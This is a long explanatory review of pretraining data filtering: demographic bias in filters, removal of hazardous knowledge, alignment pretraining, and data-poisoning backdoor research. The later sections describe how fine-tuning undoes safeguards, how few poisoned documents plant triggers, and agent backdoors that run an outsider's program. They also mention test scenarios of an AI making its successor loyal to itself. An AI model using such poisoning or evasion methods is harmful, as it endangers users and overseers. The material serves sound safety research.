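Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven text filters in the same way on their Common Crawl samples. They grouped the people mentioned in these samples by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
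|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist, mainly sexual words | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality filter trained on Reddit-linked pages | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

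The blocklist removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, but women's share of mentions fell only from 21.5% to about 21.2%. The quality filter trained on Reddit-linked pages removed proportionally more mentions of men, raising women's share to 24.7%. The shortage of women in the crawl is therefore far larger than the change either filter made.

The test may understate the blocklist's effect, because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only the sentences that contained a listed word, while C4's developers dropped the whole page. Part of the gap between women and men, however, comes from the subject matter. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, but it was not among the five most common in the full samples. The men whose mentions were removed had much the same occupations as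 men in general.

Both quality filters left the corpus with a higher proportion of toxic sentences than before. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that another filter had flagged as toxic (the paper gives both 90.5% and 93.5%). The one trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the toxic ones.

Toxicity filters also differ in what they flag as toxic. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check flagged only 36% of them. The most frequent matches for C4's blocklist were sexual words, while those for HateBase included "slave" and "blacks". By choosing a filter, a developer also chooses which kind of harm to remove and whose pages to risk losing.

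### Transgender people, and what annotators would keep

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four filters on sentences that mention a gender or a region of the world. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a finished system's inputs and outputs. The table shows the percentage of sentences each one flagged.

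| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 |

These rates are so high because the researchers calculated them only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Suppose the four filters together flag 100 out of 10,000 sentences about transgender people. A rate of 76.8% means that the blocklist flagged about 77 of those 100. To find out whether the filters remove more of the text about transgender people overall, one would need to know how many sentences per 10,000 they flag for everyone else.

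The rates also don't quite fit that description. If every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. Either some sentences entered the set in another way, or the percentages were calculated from a different total.

HateBase flags transgender mentions at a lower rate because its list contains few words associated with transgender people. The guardrails' higher rates are harder to interpret. The blocklist selected most of the transgender sentences, so they may contain more sexual language than the cisgender ones. Two of the three guardrails also tend to flag the same sentences as the blocklist. The guardrails could therefore be flagging sexual language, mentions of transgender people or both.

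The regional results need similar caution. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Stranisci and colleagues analysed any region with at least 50 sentences and treated each sentence as independent evidence, so a few pages of repetitive advertisements could produce figures like these.

They also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One such sentence, which Dolma's classifier had marked as toxic, was a medical description of scraping a wart to examine it. The students' most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it gave practical information (76 sentences) or expressed a political viewpoint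 (54).

The students agreed on 85% of their judgments. That sounds high, but two people who both keep most sentences will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.46, which implies that chance would have produced about 72% agreement. The justifications show why agreement was only moderate. Advertisements for sex work were sometimes marked for removal as degrading, while similar ones were marked to be kept so that sex workers would remain visible. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% does not apply to flagged text in general. The study gives good reason to think these filters remove much harmless text, but its results can't be used to estimate how much.

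### Dialect, wealth and place

The evidence that filters remove dialect is stronger, because Deas and colleagues counted documents before and after filtering. C4's blocklist removed 37% of the documents classified as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages from FineWeb, the share of these documents is about a thirtieth of what it is in FineWeb. Selecting educational pages therefore reduces their share far more than the blocklist does, although nobody designed that selection to judge dialect.

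Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to the mainstream English of White Americans. However, they chose documents for which the dialect classifier was at least 80% confident, and in C4 fewer than a third of the documents it labelled African American Language at that threshold contained real features of the dialect. The mainstream documents were also about 50% longer on average, and some filters favour longer documents. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect how filters treat short pages containing many rappers' names, rather than how they treat the dialect.

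Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect of wealth and place on the GPT-3-style filter that they had run on school newspapers. With the other factors held constant, each of these changes raised a newspaper's average quality score by about one percentage point:

- a doubling of local home values
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree
- a 14-point rise in the share of people living in urban areas
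- a fourfold increase in the size of the school

Together, the factors examined explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than essays on the question used for comparison.

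Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this work to 10.3 million websites in *AboutMe*. They used each site's "about" page to identify its subject, its location and often its owner's occupation, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. Dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under the GPT-3-style filter would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages and about 24% of estate agents' pages. Keeping only the top tenth would retain 38% of news correspondents' pages.

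Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that use a trained model. But Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. They also found that individuals' pages did better than organisations', the opposite of what they had expected. For example, one set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Quality filters seem to disadvantage people mainly through the subjects they write about.

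Language filters have a clearer geographical bias. The filter CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many of the affected pages mixed English with another language or listed local names and products that the filters misclassified as non-English. All four language filters gave Asian sites their lowest scores, even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length. A developer could recover some of this text by checking the language of each paragraph instead of the whole page.

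### Whether missing text changes the model

None of these audits compared a model trained on a filtered corpus with one trained on the same corpus with the missing groups' text restored. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect on trained models to future work. The most direct evidence so far is about images. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) used standardised photographs of faces to test 14 models trained on LAION-400M or the English part of LAION-5B.

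Among the larger models, those trained on the bigger dataset were 65% more likely to label a Black man "criminal" and 69% more likely to label a Latino man that way. Among the smaller models, training on the bigger dataset made the label 20% less likely for a Black man and 47% less likely for a Latino man. More data also made the models less likely to label people as apes. The training data affects such errors, but the rise in hateful captions cannot explain why the "criminal" label became more common in the larger models and less common in the smaller ones. The two datasets also differ in size and in how strictly LAION filtered them.

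For text, the best evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of filtering, in which models got worse at handling the sort of text that was removed. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting text from Reddit, and Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic documents made models worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering out a dialect probably has a similar effect, but nobody has shown how large it is. An experiment on C4's blocklist alone might find no difference, because African American Language is scarce in the corpus even without the blocklist.

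Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more of a community's writing without its consent can harm privacy, and that a model trained on poor imitations of a dialect could learn to caricature it. Lucy and colleagues add that some website owners would prefer to be left out of training data.

### Whether books and encyclopedias would do better

A corpus of encyclopedias, books and newspapers would avoid most of these filters, but editors and publishers also select what to include. Gururangan and colleagues review the research on who writes such sources. Most Wikipedia editors are men, and rural areas get less coverage. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents and the only woman is Queen Victoria. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. A 2020 survey found that Black people made up about 5% of the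 American publishing industry.

Trusted sources would therefore probably not represent people more evenly than the web does, and might do worse for anyone who writes mainly in informal settings. But a developer knows who produced the text in a trusted source, so it is easier to find out who is missing and look for more of their writing. With a web page, researchers have to guess who wrote it from names, dialect or an "about" page.

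Deliberate collection can also provide text that the web lacks. For one of their tests, Deas and colleagues used transcripts of recorded conversations from the Corpus of Regional African American Language. These show how people actually talk, and most of the 16 filters scored them higher than lyrics or tweets. But the set they used had only about 700,000 words, which would be a negligible share of a corpus of trillions of tokens unless developers repeated it many times. For ROOTS, BigScience instead held events where language researchers from different communities listed websites to include, so that people who knew a language chose its sources before any filter ran.

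## Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers also filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological or chemical weapons, out of a model. The usual safeguard is to train the model in post-training to refuse requests for such help. But the knowledge stays in the model, and users sometimes reach it with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around the refusals. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on a small dataset. According to *Deep Ignorance*, safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters. A model trained without material on a subject should be harder to misuse, because it has no hidden knowledge to recover.

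Much of the text that worries developers is published science, with named authors and reputable publishers, so choosing trusted sources would not remove it. A filter has to judge each document's content.

### A word list and a classifier

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered web text. As a stand-in for real weapons information, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of exam questions with accompanying scientific documents that is related to hazardous biology but fairly harmless in itself.

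Their filter had two stages, a word search and a classifier. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 of the stand-in documents. The word search kept every web document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the corpus. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then separated the remaining documents on the unwanted subject from those that only shared its vocabulary. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

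The "strong filter" dropped every document the word list had flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0% there. The models had 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text, so each model trained on 550 billion tokens.

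Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the original test did not reliably measure knowledge. The researchers therefore made two new versions. The first kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each answer separately without seeing the others. On the first version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. On the second, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge and common sense, even though the word list must have removed many harmless pages.

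The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier post-training safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that anyone could answer after reading a short scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods work better together. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract, every defence they tested failed.

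This weakness matters most for agents that can search the web. The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. But a capable model can also explain and combine what it finds, so that reply probably weakens as models improve.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the stand-in documents with errors, then mixed the results into the final training phase. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because even false documents taught them the subject's vocabulary.

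### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or drop a whole page. If a travel guide has one paragraph on treating malaria, the filter must either drop the guide or let the paragraph through. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes only the unwanted words. The two researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject.

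Their classifier scores each token using the text on both sides of it, since "virus" can belong to medicine or computing. They tested two ways of using the scores. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the original token.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less harm to biology than document filtering. They measured the overall effect as a slowdown:

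slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown and token removal more than a 7,000-fold one. Both slowdowns grew with model size. One filtered model began an answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The largest filtered models scored close to random guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

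Filtering protects less against an attacker than the figure of 7,000 suggests, because an attacker would fine-tune the filtered model instead of training a new one. The researchers also tested fine-tuning, comparing filtering with a leading "unlearning" method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Restoring the medical ability of the largest models took 13 times as many tokens with token removal as with unlearning, three times as many with masking, and 1.5 times as many with document filtering. The advantage of document filtering was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models, a different subject and different post-training safeguards.

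Token removal helped models learn to refuse questions about the removed subject, even though toxicity filters had left models worse at recognising toxic text. After the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and answered other questions normally. The model with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think that refusal is easy to learn when the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily set different rules for each.

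Even a small increase in labelling errors made token filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text and training for longer, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. The researchers also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

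### Protein models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for protein language models, which are trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release these models for download, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data in case someone tries to use a model to design a dangerous virus.

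In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein language models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They scored the models' predictions about mutations by how well the predictions matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The table shows how much the score rose between the smallest and largest models.

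| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Filtering removed most of the larger models' progress on viruses and almost none of their progress elsewhere. But fine-tuning on the proteins that had been filtered out restored nearly all of the lost progress. Fine-tuning the largest model took $47 to $79 of rented computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. However, each result comes from a single training run.

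Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker with suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. *Deep Ignorance* had already conceded that 10,000 training steps is not very many, but argued that good text would be harder to get than the computing, perhaps costing tens of thousands of dollars and requiring expert help. That argument is weaker for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

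Restricting access to the most sensitive data may still be practical, and it would make filtering more useful because an attacker could not simply download what the filter removed. In models with 650 million parameters, leaving out only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries) damaged predictions about viruses nearly two thirds as much as leaving out 4.8%. The damage was mostly limited to the removed virus families.

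### What developers filter, and the cost to science

Companies say little about their filters. OpenAI said it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, reusing filters from GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. In a summary published under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI describes the text used to train GPT-6 Astra as "curated and filtered for quality and safety".

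Anthropic has published an experiment with numbers. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier judged harmful on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

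(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

This effect is modest, but the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models until the unfiltered one scored above 50% on the standard biology test.

Of the classification methods Chen and colleagues tried, prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged in the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages.

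When researchers filtered more aggressively, they mainly lost ordinary chemistry and biology. This loss is the most common objection to filtering, since the same facts can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. The evidence is mixed on how much science a developer must give up. In a post about *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say they were surprised that removing about 10% of the data did so little harm, and suggest that filtering too little is the more common mistake. But they measured the harm to biology with school and college questions, which would not show whether a model had become less useful to a working virologist.

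A developer could avoid part of this trade-off by releasing a filtered model to the public and giving approved scientists a version trained further on the missing text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that adding the text back would take a developer fairly little compute. In 2026 Anthropic called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives a model one fixed set of capabilities. The company points to research on confining sensitive knowledge to one part of a model's parameters, which a developer can then remove for most users.

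### Stories about misbehaving AI

Some researchers want to filter text about AI. The web contains many novels, films and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on this text and then told that it is an AI assistant might behave like the AI systems in it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

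Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered with a word list to remove most discussion of AI, which cut about 9% of documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The documents imitated news reports, research papers and science fiction.

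Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered one good and one bad course of action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to the model's own goals. The researchers wrote stories to match the questions drawn from articles, but none to match those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

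| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both was no better than adding good examples alone. Many of the good stories show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered training data contained very few such choices. Maini and colleagues similarly found that rewriting harmful web pages worked better than deleting them.

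The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the bad one half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may mean only that the models had no strong preference. The bad stories also made no difference on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on extra bad stories chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, although bad stories added late in training had a lasting effect.

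The benefit of the good stories lasted better. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the stories only in the last 1% of base training, so a developer could try this without restarting training. Average scores on seven general tests fell by two to four percentage points.

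Tice and colleagues tested their models with quiz questions, which are much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. The models were too weak to attempt such tasks. The good stories did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Each model was also trained only once, with simpler post-training than leading companies use. Developers are nevertheless paying attention to pretraining data, and OpenAI lists the composition of that data among the changes that made GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor.

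Deletion may suit technical details better than stories. A paper on how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a later model work out when someone is watching. Chen and colleagues likewise propose removing research that describes effective strategies for deception or sabotage. A model would need specific facts to use such strategies, and filtering has worked better against facts than against general tendencies. However, a model trained without this material would be less useful to safety researchers.

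### The same tools in a censor's hands

Filters that remove dangerous knowledge from training data can also be used to remove other subjects. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that governments and AI companies can use safety methods to control what people learn. It counts a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. Of the methods the paper examines, pretraining filters need the most money and expertise but change a model most deeply.

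Ball and Hackemann's main example is China, where 2023 rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by filtering problematic information out of their training data and compiling lists of sensitive keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. A government can also affect foreign models without changing their filters. Western models censor their answers when users write in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to state control over the Chinese text available for training.

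In these examples, censors used keyword lists before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, so they did not need the recent research. Better filters could still help them remove whole viewpoints, which keyword lists do badly. Ball and Hackemann call for competition between models, better auditing and public education, not an end to safety research.

The weaknesses of filtering also limit its use for censorship. Someone with a downloadable model could paste a banned history into the prompt or fine-tune the model on it, and a history book is much easier to find than expert text on weapons. People who can use only a state-approved chatbot can do neither. They may not notice the gap, because missing training data can look like ordinary ignorance, while a refusal shows that the chatbot is withholding something.

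## Estimating how many poisoned documents would change a model

Poisoned documents can be about anything, so developers can't filter them out by subject, as they can with dangerous knowledge. Since some may get through, developers need to know how many it takes to change a model.

The answer also decides whether larger corpora are safer. Suppose the attacker has to control a share *p* of the training text. If the corpus holds *D* tokens and each poisoned document holds *t*, the attacker needs

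*p* × *D* ÷ *t* documents

which grows in step with the corpus. With a share of 0.1% and documents of 1,680 tokens, that is about 60,000 documents for a corpus of 100 billion tokens and 18 million for one of 30 trillion. A larger corpus would then be safer, because it dilutes the poison. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, dilution gives no protection. A larger corpus might even be more exposed, since it draws on more sites where someone could plant text.

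### Poisoning a fixed share of the corpus

Pretraining is expensive, so early research on poisoning language models mostly added the poison during later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead pretrained models from scratch, ranging from 604 million to seven billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poison. They then post-trained every model on clean data, first with sample answers and then with preference training. They tested four planted behaviours, each in its own set of models.

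| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered responses |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | Models above a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent change |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact, in comparisons | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

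Three of the four behaviours survived safety training. Safety training overwrote the third, although the trigger often made those models incoherent, so the poison still had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. The test for the fourth behaviour was fairly loose, because it counted a success whenever the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, even if it would have written neither.

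The researchers also tested smaller shares of poison for the gibberish behaviour. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### Keeping the number of documents fixed

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus by keeping the number the same while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion parameters on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations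 of model and corpus. For each combination they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and they trained each version three times with different random settings, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that the average token is as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger over 300 prompts, and counted an average rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

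The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 for every model and every corpus, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the corpus that is.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% |
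| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls more than fortyfold from the first row to the last, yet the attack worked in every row. If success had depended on the share, the largest corpus would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the 12-billion-token run.

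Another possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, so in the main runs the growth of the model might have happened to cancel out the growth of the corpus. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text are evidence against this, because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model's size.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, at three stages of its pretraining, the last of which had seen four times as much clean text as the first. They trained each version on poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and all three learned the switch from about the same amount of that text.

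The number held roughly constant in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of which planted the same switch to German. In all three cases the model switched in more than 80% of triggered responses once the dataset contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

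attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. Under this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the data about as well.

The threshold depends on how the developer trains the model. When researchers made the adjustments to GPT-3.5 during fine-tuning 16 times smaller, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. In the Pythia runs, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training step. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training. The more general finding is that the number needed barely changes with the amount of clean text.

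That finding was also tested only over a limited range. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens is 115 times larger than the largest in the experiment, and 250 such documents would make up one in 71 million of its tokens. The runs used 10 to 40 training tokens per parameter, while developers now often use hundreds or thousands. The number of documents needed may rise gradually beyond the tested range. But even if it rose tenfold, the attacker would need only 2,500 documents, far fewer than the millions that a fixed share of 0.1% would require.

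Repeating data during training could lower the number of poisoned documents needed. If a repeated document has the same effect as a new one, which Souly and colleagues did not test, 42 poisoned documents would be enough in a source that the developer trains on six times.

### What later training removes

The 72 models were base models, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish would survive realistic post-training. They did run smaller tests of whether the switch to German persisted. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly. In one run, each doubling of the clean text lowered the rate by about the same amount, so removing the last traces of the attack would take a very long time. Runs that began with nearly identical success rates also declined at different speeds, and the researchers could not explain why.

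Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues built a small imitation of safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero in Pythia and, with 100 such examples, to below 30% in GPT-3.5. The test favours the defender, though, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that way.

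Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor that produces gibberish might survive ordinary post-training, since it did so in their models. They saw a clear effect at a million tokens but not at 100,000, the next dose down. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two. The two studies also used different documents, so it remains uncertain whether a backdoor from 250 documents would still work in a finished chatbot.

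The evidence on more harmful behaviour is also mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that some backdoors persisted through safety training, especially in larger models. But the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning a model on a large amount of malicious text, which someone who can only post on the web could not do.

### Planting an action in an agent

Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that carry out requests by typing commands on a user's computer, and tried to plant a command that would run an outsider's program there.

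The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: training on sample answers, preference training, and practice on command-line tasks with checkable results. They tested two types of trigger: one that can occur in a user's ordinary request, and one that appears only if an attacker puts it in front of the agent.

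For each type, they wrote about 1,000 new prompts and ran the agent 32 times on each. In their main measure, a prompt is a success for the attacker if the planted command appears in at least one of the 32 attempts. They also report the share of all attempts in which it appears. The table gives both measures after the last stage of post-training, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 attempts | Each attempt |
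|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs in ordinary requests | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Occurs in ordinary requests | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Occurs in ordinary requests | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Inserted by an attacker | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Inserted by an attacker | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Inserted by an attacker | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures can differ widely. If every attempt had the same chance *q* of producing the command, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 attempts would be

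1 − (1 − *q*)³²

With *q* = 1.8%, this gives 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes must therefore have been concentrated on a few prompts, while most never produced the command. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The per-attempt rate is a better guide to the risk for a user who makes a single request.

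Post-training did not remove the backdoor. With the four-billion-parameter model and the trigger that occurs in ordinary requests, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after training on sample answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Before post-training, it averaged 30.2% and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs. Hu and colleagues think the base model had learned the association but not yet the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested only the base model could have missed the backdoor.

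Standard tests would not have revealed the backdoor either. The poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training, and clean models never produced it.

The content of the documents mattered as well as their quantity. Hu and colleagues tried two ways of writing them, and the table above shows results for the more effective one. The other produced 32-attempt rates of 3.2% and 0.0% for the largest model at the same 0.1% share.

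### Why 250 documents is not a general threshold

Hu and colleagues' main runs all poisoned the same share of the same corpus. Like Zhang and colleagues' runs, they therefore cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned documents from the effect of their number. The additional runs with less poison come closer. The table shows the 32-attempt rate for the trigger that an attacker inserts, with one training run per cell. The three models trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively.

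| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
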